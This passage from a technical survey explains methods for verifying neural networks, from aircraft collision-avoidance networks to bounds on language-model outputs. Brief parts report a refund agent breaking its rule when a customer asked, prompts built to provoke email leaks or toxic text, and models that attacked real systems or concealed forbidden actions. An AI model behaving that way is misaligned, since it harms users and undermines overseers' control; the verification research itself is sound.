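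The selected situations can also be very narrow. For example, one property requires the network to advise "strong left" for a nearby intruder even if it has just advised "weak right". As quoted in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021), the property applies only when the intruder is 2,000 to 7,000 feet away and its heading is within 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, of directly opposite.

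### Working backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the networks and the aircraft together avoid collisions. To make the task as easy for the networks as they could, they assumed that sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder never turns. A system that fails under these conditions can hardly be considered safe under worse ones.

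They also changed the system slightly, adding a step called quantization that rounds the state of the encounter to a grid before a network runs. The grid spacing was at first 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Because rounding leaves only finitely many possible inputs, the verifier can run the network on each of them without analysing its layers.

The search starts from the collisions. With that grid, 4 cells cover the circle of 500 feet around the intruder. There are 11 ranges for the ownship's speed, 12 for the intruder's and 240 for the heading. Multiplying these by 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical motion (same altitude, or converging) gives 1,267,200 partitions of the unsafe states. For each partition, the algorithm repeats three steps:

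1. It computes the exact set of states from which the last advisory would have led into the partition one second later.
2. It runs the networks on every grid cell in that set and keeps the cells where a network really does issue that advisory.
3. It treats the remaining states as the new target and goes back another second.

If no states remain, no path leads to that part of the collision zone. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's operating range, it has found a path from a valid starting state to a collision. Rounding could have created this path, so Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks without rounding. If the replay doesn't end in a collision, they make the grid finer and search again. They proved that this procedure ends with either a safety proof for the rounded system or a real collision in the original one.

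Some encounters ended in collisions, usually within a minute. In one, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the ownship flies at 114. The ownship has already cleared the intruder's path and would be safe if it flew straight on. At a distance of about 54,500 feet, the network advises a weak right turn, and it keeps advising right turns for 54 seconds, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart. In another case, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get away. A third collision takes 159 seconds to develop. Just before it, the advice changes from weak left to strong right as the intruder's bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range.

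A proof succeeded for fast aircraft. With the ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and a finer grid, the algorithm checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. This result applies only to the networks with rounded inputs, not to the original networks. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft at these speeds can close by more than 2,000 feet in that time, so it doesn't rule out a collision between checks. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the search found a real collision at 964.

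Developers had assessed the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters, drawn from realistic distributions and including sensor noise. To see what random testing would have found under their own assumptions, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each kind of vertical motion, with starting states spread evenly over the operating range. A batch contained about 17 collisions on average when the aircraft flew at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they were converging vertically, so most of the converging batches contained none. In the 150 million converging runs, no collision involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

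The simulations instead measured how much the system lowers the overall risk of collision. A system can lower that risk and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it, as in the chase from behind.

An invariant would remove the need to search through whole encounters. Teuber and colleagues took one from the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues and applied their method to networks from VCAS, a simplified open-source version of the vertical system. For level flight, they proved that the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe, taking about 20 minutes for each. They also found a case in which a network unsafely reverses to a descent after advising a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, with the descent at the same rate.

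VCAS has a horizontal counterpart, HCAS. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved that VCAS and HCAS networks avoid collisions as long as the aircraft's motion stays within set bounds, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed those bounds. Their HCAS proof held both aircraft's speeds fixed and still took 227 hours of processor time, according to Bak and Tran.

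### Storing the disagreements

If the table is the specification, a network can be wrong at some grid points as long as a program stores the correct answers for them. Christensen and colleagues built such a system, called a Safety Net, for HCAS and VCAS. They train the networks on the entire table, run them on every grid point, and store the table's advisory wherever a network disagrees with it. In flight, the program rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and uses the stored advisory if there is one. Otherwise, it runs the network. The combined system therefore matches the table at every grid point however inaccurate the network is, although a less accurate network needs a larger store.

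| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The whole system answers in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and ACAS X needs one answer a second. The claimed memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, but HCAS and VCAS have far smaller tables. HCAS has about 2.15 million grid points, so a plain array with one byte per advisory would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of its Safety Net. The same calculation for VCAS gives about 35 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS system to 20 MiB.

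They also warn that their figures are not estimates for a real product. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds from zero to about 1,000. A similarly fine grid over the full range would have about 1.2 billion points for each network. The 45 networks that both Reluplex and Bak and Tran analysed were also an early prototype, so neither the collisions nor the proofs apply to a system in service.

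The guarantee holds at grid points, but real aircraft are almost always between them. Rounding to a grid point gives every state an advisory, but it can move the state a long way. In HCAS, neighbouring grid points are 9 degrees apart in bearing and, at the longest ranges, 8,000 feet apart in distance. The original system interpolates the scores instead, which can give a different advisory. Jeannin and colleagues show that interpolation can make an advisory the best choice in the middle of a cell even though it is not the best at any corner. A Safety Net with rounding therefore reproduces the table's entries exactly, but not always the advisories that the original system would give between grid points.

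The first Safety Net, which Damour, De Grancey and colleagues built in 2021, gave a stronger guarantee. According to Christensen and colleagues, the designers divided the space of situations into boxes and used network verifiers to check each one. A box passed only if every advisory the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. All other boxes went into the store. This check also covers the points between grid points, but it requires a proof about the network for each box instead of a single run for each point. The designers limited the analysis to aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds, which left three inputs and 304,000 boxes.

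Another way to cover a region of inputs is to compare two networks. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, join a large network and its compressed version into one network that computes the difference between their outputs, and then bound that difference over a set of inputs. If no score can differ by more than ε, the compressed network gives the same advice wherever the original's best score leads the next by more than 2ε. Near the boundary between two advisories, where the lead is smaller, the bound does not guarantee that the advice matches.

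A combined system that agrees with the table, whether at points or over regions, inherits the table's guarantee but gains no further guarantee from that agreement. If the system gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point, anything proved about the table's advisories at those points also holds for the system's, but the system also repeats every mistake the table makes there. A Safety Net built around the vertical table that Jeannin and colleagues examined would reproduce its advice at all 15 billion failing points. Copying the table more accurately may also not prevent the collision in which the ownship turns at once but too late, because Bak and Tran suggest that the system's range is too short. Outsiders can't easily check this, since the developers told Jia and Rinard that regulations prevented them from releasing the original training data.

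To correct the policy, Jeannin and colleagues proposed building the safe regions into ACAS X itself, for example by checking each final advisory against them and replacing any that fails. This check would enforce the network premise from outside, whether the advisory came from a table or a network, as long as some advisory still passes.

### Why the method needs few inputs

Jia and Rinard proposed rounding the inputs as a general way to verify small controllers. Their version of the horizontal system has 32 values for distance, 41 for each of two angles and 4 for each of two speeds, which makes 860,672 combinations. A computer can run the network on all of them in less than a second and then check any number of properties against the recorded outputs. The result is exact. If the check uses the same program that will run in the aircraft, it also avoids the rounding errors that can make other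 verifiers' results wrong.

Using a larger network adds little time to the full check. When the network grew from five hidden layers of 50 neurons to seven of 100, the time rose from 0.4 to 0.9 seconds. A conventional verifier's time to check a single property rose from 0.6 to 171 seconds.

The number of inputs, however, matters a great deal, because each new input multiplies the number of combinations. One more angle with 41 values would turn 860,672 grid points into 35 million, and a second would turn them into 1.4 billion. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, a small size for image recognition, there are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images. No computer could run a network on all of them or store a table of the right answers.

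## Proofs from the weights of a language model

Language models read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. There are more sequences of 51 tokens than black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and a conversation with a customer can run to thousands of tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only run the model and look at the results needs, in the worst case, about as many runs as there are inputs. A verifier that uses the weights can reason about a set of inputs at once, but someone has to describe the set first.

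### Describing the inputs

The input set for the car on the straight road was a pair of ranges in metres. In the refund agent's state Open, the customer has not yet confirmed, and the network premise requires that the model issue no refund, whatever the conversation so far. The verifier therefore needs a formula that picks out all conversations without a confirmation. Searching for the word "yes" would fail, because "Yes, I can see the charge" doesn't confirm anything and "go ahead" does. Nobody has a formula that gets such cases right, or one that picks out the wider set of requests for which a refund would be wrong. A program that could do either would probably be another language model, which would need its own proof.

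Agarwal and colleagues conclude that verification is feasible only for sets with a symbolic description, such as a regular language, a pattern that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. Order numbers and dates follow patterns of this kind, but consent does not.

The rule that refunds go to the original card avoids part of this difficulty. A verifier can check a refund's destination against the order record without interpreting the conversation, so the property is easy to state for every possible conversation. But it is probably false. In the run that Uddin and colleagues reported, the customer only had to ask for a refund to the wrong card for the model to break the rule, so even a perfect verifier would return a counterexample for a model like that one.

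### Small shifts in the embeddings

Most research on verifying language models uses a different input set. A transformer, the type of network behind almost all language models, first replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Researchers usually let each of these numbers vary by up to ε and try to prove that a property holds for every point in the resulting box. The small version of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers per token, so even an eight-token sentence gives the verifier 6,144 inputs, compared with five for the aircraft networks.

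Every point in such a box around an image is a possible image, but almost no point in a box around a sentence corresponds to any text, because the tokens' embeddings are isolated points. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. A box of that size contains no text except the original sentence. A proof over the box shows that the model is not oversensitive near that sentence, but it doesn't cover any other sentence.

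Paraphrases lie much further away. A set that Zhang and colleagues built from five paraphrases of equal length was up to 3,500 times as wide as the box. Prompt injection lies outside a box of any size, because planted text adds tokens and the box only covers inputs with a fixed number of tokens. An attacker also has no reason to keep the change small.

A verifier can build its set from real alternatives instead. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) collect the embeddings of each token's synonyms and take the smallest convex region that contains them. Together these regions cover every combination of synonyms, so the sentences don't have to be listed. Ten words with five candidates each make almost 10 million sentences. But the regions also contain blends of synonyms that no text produces, and a proof can fail because of a blend even if the property holds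 for every sentence. The set still excludes rewordings that change the order or number of words.

### Why attention is hard to bound

Whatever the input set, the verifier has to carry it through the network's layers, and the difficult operation is attention, through which each position in a text takes in information from other positions. An attention head gives every token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average:

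sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

output = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ

The query q comes from the position that is reading, and the key kⱼ and value vⱼ come from token j. The query has d entries. The second line is the softmax function.

Attention multiplies varying quantities by each other, whereas a linear layer multiplies them by fixed weights. If a verifier bounds the two factors in an attention product separately, it ignores how they depend on each other, and the resulting range can be wider than the true one. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x · x lies between 0 and 1, but multiplying the two ranges gives −1 to 1.

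Softmax causes a similar loss. Suppose a head reads two tokens with values 10 and 8, and each score can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Bounding the weights separately gives an output between 4.8 and 13.2. But the weights add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of 10 and 8, and its true range is 8.5 to 9.5.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves this step exactly. Suppose each score has a known range and the verifier must find the smallest possible weighted average of fixed values. Raising one score while the others stay fixed moves the average in only one direction, so in the worst case every score is at one end of its range. The tokens with the smallest values have their highest scores, and the rest have their lowest. The verifier therefore sorts the tokens by value and only has to find where the scores switch from highest to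 lowest. For 128 tokens, this leaves 129 candidates instead of 2¹²⁸.

The tests used small image classifiers that use attention between patches of an image. One of them distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones and divides each image into 16 patches. When every pixel could change by up to 0.03, CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images and the new method certified 77.8%. When the limit was 0.05, CROWN certified 0.2% and the new method 26.0%. With all ten digits, the new method certified only 1.2% at a limit of 0.03.

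Rezazadeh and Davoodi also proved that no method that uses only the ranges of the scores can do better. Further improvement requires information about how scores vary together or how a token's score relates to its value. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that these relationships are the main source of difficulty.

If the query is fixed, the exact worst case is easy to compute. Let hⱼ be the part of token j's value that matters for the property, such as its effect on the choice between two next tokens. The head's output exceeds a number λ exactly when

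exp(s₁)(h₁ − λ) + … + exp(sₙ)(hₙ − λ) > 0.

Each term depends on only one token, so the verifier can maximise the terms separately. The worst case is the value of λ at which these maxima add up to zero. The verifier can handle lists of synonyms just as easily by fixing each candidate for the query in turn. For the ten words with five candidates each, it needs a few hundred scores to cover all 10 million sentences.

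This works for one head whose tokens vary independently. After the first layer, each position contains information from earlier ones, so changing an early word also changes later queries. Ataei proves that the problem is NP-hard when the query and a key both vary within boxes, even with two tokens. Once the score can vary by 1.12 or more, enough to roughly triple a token's weight relative to the others, no efficient method can always keep its error within 1/200 of the output's range unless P = NP.

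For smaller changes, Ataei gives a method that puts the attention weights, the shifts in the tokens and their products into a single optimisation problem. Its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. Earlier verifiers for attention had no such guarantee, and a failed proof could mean either that the model was fragile or that the bounds were loose. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the method's bounds were tighter than CROWN's, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each test perturbs the vectors that one head reads, so it doesn't show how errors would build up over GPT-2's 12 layers.

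### Certified attention patterns in GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues apply such bounds to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand. Researchers in this field often identify what an attention head does by looking at individual inputs. A certified query extends one such observation to every input in a box around the original. Researchers can use it to show that the same token gets the most attention throughout the box, that chosen tokens together keep at least a certain share of the attention, or that attention stays about as concentrated as it was on the original input.

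The method doesn't need softmax to certify the top token, because the token with the highest score also gets the highest weight. It writes each other token's score minus the top token's score as a quadratic polynomial in the shifts of the embeddings. When each shift is scaled to lie between −1 and 1, an upper bound on the polynomial is roughly the constant term plus the absolute values of all other coefficients. If this bound is negative for every other token, the top token keeps the highest score. CROWN instead replaces the product of query and key with linear bounds, which loses much of the connection between the two.

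The table shows how often each method certified the top token. The last column gives the share of cases in which an attack searched the box and found no change in the top token, so no sound method should be able to certify a larger share.

| Model and layer | ε | Zhang and colleagues | CROWN | Intervals | No change found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% |
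| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% |

At the first layer (layer 0), the method certifies almost every case that can be certified. The attack changed the top token in the remaining 27% of cases, even though the box is too small to contain any other word. Attention patterns in GPT-2 are therefore often fragile, and better bounds would not help in those cases.

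The layer 1 results rest on weaker evidence. The method gets past the first layer by approximating it with a linear function and adding an allowance for the error. A fully proved allowance exists, but the reported results use a smaller one, estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. Zhang and colleagues describe all their certificates as sound, and their attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests. But a sampled maximum can still fall short of the true one, so these rates are not proofs in the sense of the carry-over rule. The method is also slow, taking about 45 minutes per sample on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters.

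The method can also certify GPT-2's next token, which is closer to an agent's action. At an ε of 0.002, it showed that the most likely token stays ahead of the next 19 most likely tokens for 45 of 50 prompts, and ahead of every other token in the vocabulary for 20. These results also use the sampled allowance.

Even a proved certificate about an attention head is little evidence that the model behaves well. Zhang and colleagues trained a tiny two-head transformer to find a repeated token. One head's attention was very stable, but the task depended on the other, whose attention shifted with the input. They also removed one head from each of 20 such models. Average accuracy under attack was 84.5% when they removed the more stable head, and 78.5% when they chose the head by a standard measure of sensitivity.

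### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) aimed to prove a claim about all inputs, which a box around one sentence can't support. They introduced the idea of using an understanding of the model to shorten the proof. They trained a one-layer transformer with one attention head on a task called Max-of-K, in which the model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They trained it with 151 random seeds, and the resulting models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

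The model has only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can run it on all of them. This proves the model's exact accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and each additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

The weights show how the models solve the task. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each increase of one in a number raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by 3.4. A number's position in the sequence hardly affects its score. A proof can therefore check only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and use the results to derive a bound for all other sequences. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows some of them, with averages over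 the 151 models.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation of the attention scores and the copying as well | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Replace the table of scores by its main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what the pattern leaves out | 2²² | 28.4% |

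The second strategy takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The later strategies lose far more because of what the explanation leaves out. In the table of attention scores, for example, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next-strongest pattern. The remainder looks like noise and has almost no effect in practice. But unless the proof establishes how the noise in different parts of the model combines, it has to allow for the worst combination.

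Gross and colleagues call these "structureless errors" and identify them as the main obstacle to compact proofs. The errors compound from one component to the next, and the proved accuracy can fall to almost zero even when the real errors are tiny. In a single-layer model, when a strategy applied the cruder bound to the direct path around the attention head, the proved accuracy was 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

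Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. An explanation of the model can therefore replace computation, but only if it accounts for nearly everything the model does.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for an agent's policy, because the network premise has to hold in every safe state. An accuracy of 99.92% allows more than 13,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, so if the task were a safety rule, a typical model from this experiment would break it. A compact proof would need to establish the rule for every input in the set, and one unexplained component could prevent that.

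### Explanations based on a stand-in network

Gross and colleagues explained their small model directly, but researchers rarely do this with large models. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network whose units, called features, are easier to label. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vectors that pass between layers, using only a few active features at a time. A transcoder does the same for the output of a multilayer perceptron, the part of each block that processes every position separately. A person then interprets the second network's features and treats them as an explanation of the original model.

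Ladner and Althoff tested whether such explanations survive small changes in wording. In their main example, the strongest features for a request relate to growing a pathogen, but replacing one word with a synonym makes them relate to workplace culture instead. An auditor relying on those features would let the request through. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, the worst single-word change they found left roughly 11 of the 20 strongest features in place, averaged over the layers. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 5 remained. Other models and stand-ins were often more stable, but all five model families showed the effect.

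Some of this instability comes from the model being explained. GPT-2 predicts a different next token after 21% of the single-word changes, and a faithful explanation should change when the model's computation does. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure how far the stand-in departs from the model. They call the stand-in δ-equivalent to the model on a set of inputs if every number in its output is within δ of the corresponding number in the model's output. They find such a δ by running a network verifier on the difference between the two outputs, as Xiang and Shao did for a network and its compressed version.

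Ladner and Althoff verified a δ below 1 for the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, which is about as much as the model's own vectors shift under the same changes of wording. The gap grows in later layers. The differences that attacks actually found grow too, so loose bounds are not the explanation. Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features in the last layers can still be interpreted meaningfully.

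Including the verifier's bounds in the training of the autoencoder at layer 6 reduced the gap, lowering the verified δ by about 90%. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the strongest throughout the set. A stand-in that matches the model closely may still have no feature for some unsafe concept, and an auditor would then never see that concept.

Each of these proofs covers only one layer. Ladner and Althoff propose to join them by showing that every possible output of one block lies within the input set assumed for the next, the same reasoning that extends an invariant from one step to many. They haven't yet managed this because their input sets, built from the vectors that sample sentences produce, are too small to contain all of the previous block's possible outputs. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the set is too small by a factor of about five.

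### The retreat from complete explanations

A compact proof for a large model would need a nearly complete explanation of the model, and two of the largest interpretability teams no longer make such explanations their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can test directly. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

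Urgency is a large part of the reason. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more of what leads to its actions. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents where its models attacked real computer systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Translation tools can alert a person to a suspicious run, but they don't bound what the model will do on other inputs.

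Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanations. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for tangled neurons, and that most neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of the units examined have one main function. The commentator thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work solid but overstated in some ways, because the much lower earlier estimates measured something different. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the task.

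If Cammarata is right, researchers could do without the stand-in network, and the gap between it and the model would no longer matter. But a neuron's label summarises only the texts that activate it most strongly, while a proof must bound the neuron's effect for every text in the set. The proof must also bound the effects of the remaining 10% of units and of the other units' secondary functions. Unexplained remainders of this kind ruined the shorter proofs for Max-of-K.

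## Bounds on what a language model will output for given prompts

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it usually samples the next token from those probabilities. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Several methods analyze these probabilities or sampled replies instead of the weights, so they don't require bounding attention or explaining the network's components. Most also start from known prompts, which avoids the problem of describing a set of conversations, such as all those in which the customer has not confirmed. A person can check whether the customer has confirmed in a single conversation by reading it.

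These methods bound the probability that a reply complies with a rule, which is a weaker result than the network premise. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so if the program samples from the full distribution, every forbidden reply has some chance of appearing.

### A tree of possible replies

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute such bounds by searching a tree. The root is the empty reply, each branch adds a token, and each node carries the probability that a reply begins that way. The user supplies an oracle, a deterministic program that reads a reply and decides whether it complies. The verifier, also called BEAVER, then repeats three steps:

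1. It selects the most probable node that it has not yet resolved.
2. If the node is a finished reply, the oracle classifies it as complying or violating.
3. If the reply is unfinished, the model runs once on the prompt and the text so far (a forward pass), and every possible next token becomes a new node.

The lower bound on compliance is the total probability of the replies classified as complying. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those classified as violating. Both bounds hold after every step, so the user can stop at any time. For rules where later tokens cannot undo a violation, the oracle can also check unfinished replies, and BEAVER drops a branch as soon as it breaks the rule.

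Suppose a customer has asked the refund agent about order 17 but has not confirmed a refund. Any refund call is then a violation, and nothing the model writes afterwards can undo it. The example below uses invented probabilities and adds a whole phrase at each step to keep the tree small.

| Forward pass | Text so far (probability) | Reply ends here | Refund call begins | Unresolved continuations | Bounds on compliance |
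|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet (1.00) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 to 0.96 |
| 2 | "Shall I refund order 17?" (0.80) | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| 3 | "Your order qualifies." (0.10) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.78 to 0.89 |

After the first pass, 0.96 of the probability is unresolved. The two phrases in the next rows account for 0.90 of it, and all other openings account for 0.06. After three passes, the agent's probability of complying is guaranteed to be at least 0.78, and its probability of breaking the rule at least 0.11. The remaining 0.11 covers replies that the search has not reached.

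Wadhwa and colleagues prove that expanding the most probable node first takes the fewest forward passes. Suppose the user wants to resolve everything more probable than some tolerance ε. Any method that expands one node per forward pass has to expand every unfinished reply above ε. A continuation is never more probable than the text it continues, so taking the most probable node first expands only those replies. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, storing every child would take a lot of memory. BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most likely children and counts the rest as complying in the upper bound, so the bound remains sound.

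### How tight the bounds are

The experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of violation: leaking a real email address, writing insecure C or C++ code, and producing toxic text. For each task, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts that combined a request with instructions meant to provoke a violation. Replies could have at most 16 tokens in the email task and 32 in the others. A prompt counted as risky if the upper bound on compliance was below 90%, as safe if the lower bound was at least 90%, and as open otherwise.

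The comparison method samples whole replies and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are also sound, but a repeated reply does not tighten them, and each sample requires one forward pass per token. The table shows the average bounds on the probability of a non-toxic reply.

| Model | BEAVER | Sampling | Risky / safe / open prompts with BEAVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.684–0.908 | 0.654–0.997 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
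| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.566–0.786 | 0.552–0.996 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.031–0.317 | 0.020–0.954 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.004–0.394 | 0.002–0.977 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.022–0.237 | 0.011–0.972 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On this task, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as sampling did, using less than a quarter as many forward passes. On the insecure code task, it proved only 1.2 times as many prompts risky. In the email task, where a few addresses account for most of the probability, the two methods classified almost all prompts the same way, but sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes as BEAVER.

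Safety is often harder to prove than risk because a refusal can be worded in many ways, each of them improbable. In an experiment on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, BEAVER treated a sampled piece of reasoning as part of the prompt and bounded only the answer. In 301 cases, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's reasoning contained a decision to refuse a toxic request. BEAVER proved the answer safe in one of these cases and risky in nine, and could not prove either for the other 291.

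Tighter bounds take more computation. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrowed the average gap from 0.39 to 0.15 but raised the number of forward passes per prompt from about 220 to about 6,100. Longer replies also take more computation, and an agent may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it issues a tool call.

The bounds apply only when the program samples tokens from the model's unmodified probabilities. Many deployed systems favour likely tokens more strongly. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, 104 of the 300 code prompts for Qwen3-4B changed category, mostly from open to safe. If the program always takes the most likely token, each prompt has only one reply, so verifying a prompt only requires running it once. In that setting, 85 prompts were risky and 215 were safe.

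In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree, but only for violations. They steer the search with a direction in the model's internal vectors that they associate with harmful replies. A misleading direction makes the search less efficient, but the lower bound on the violation rate stays sound because it is the sum of the exact probabilities of the violations found. In one test on a model with 3 billion parameters, ordinary sampling found no violation in about 1,000 generated tokens, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 4.9% for the violation rate. With the same budget, the search proved that the rate is at least 0.00006%. This shows that the model can break the rule, but it hardly narrows the interval. Some of the other lower bounds were around 10⁻³⁰, too small to matter in practice. The method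 cannot prove a prompt safe because it gives no upper bound on the violation rate.

### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

Probabilistic model checking, an older technique, computes exact probabilities for a finite system whose steps are random. Users state properties in a language such as probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express the probability that an event eventually happens or that a condition always holds. One example is the probability that the refund agent's reply eventually contains a refund call.

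*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) turns a language model into a finite model by pruning its tree of possible outputs. At each step, the method keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k. All other tokens lead to a single end state with no text. A separate program scores each text, for example for gendered words, and a standard model checker computes the probability that a given property holds.

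In one experiment, Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" by five tokens, with α at 0.8 and k at 15. The text had a 3.65% probability of leaning male and a 0.30% probability of leaning female. Computing the first figure required building and checking a model with about 255,000 states, which took more than 13 hours.

The results are exact only for the pruned tree. With α at 0.8, up to 20% of the probability can go to the end state at each step, or up to 67% over five steps, and more where the limit k takes effect. The 3.65% is therefore a lower bound for the real model, and a result of zero would not prove that the event never happens. When Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb lowered k from 32,000 to 9 in a two-token test on Gemma-2B, the result fell from 0.5% to 0.4%.

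Pruning is especially risky for safety rules because training makes forbidden actions unlikely, so the method tends to remove them from the analysis. Nazeri and colleagues found a token that the model rarely produced but that led to harmful replies once it appeared. BEAVER also leaves unlikely branches unexplored, but it includes their probability in the gap between its bounds. Adding the probability of the end state to the PCTL result would give a similar upper bound on the chance that the event eventually happens.

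### Replacing the model with an automaton

A tree covers replies to one prompt, but a weighted automaton could cover every text that fits a pattern. A weighted automaton has finitely many states and a number on each transition. It assigns a number to a text by multiplying the numbers along each path that spells the text, then adding the products. Agarwal and colleagues propose turning a transformer into a weighted automaton because standard algorithms can compare two automata or combine one with a formal rule.

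They first rewrite an attention head as a process that reads one token at a time. With the query fixed, two running totals are enough to compute the head's weighted average:

Nᵢ = Nᵢ₋₁ + exp(sᵢ)vᵢ

Dᵢ = Dᵢ₋₁ + exp(sᵢ)

Here sᵢ and vᵢ are the score and value of token i, and the output after n tokens is Nₙ/Dₙ.

The totals can take infinitely many values, so this process is not yet a finite automaton. The next step is to build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, each up to θ tokens long. Each cell holds the model's output for its beginning and ending joined together. If the table has rank r, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows, an automaton with r states reproduces the outputs exactly for texts of up to θ tokens. If the table is only close to rank r, the automaton approximates the outputs.

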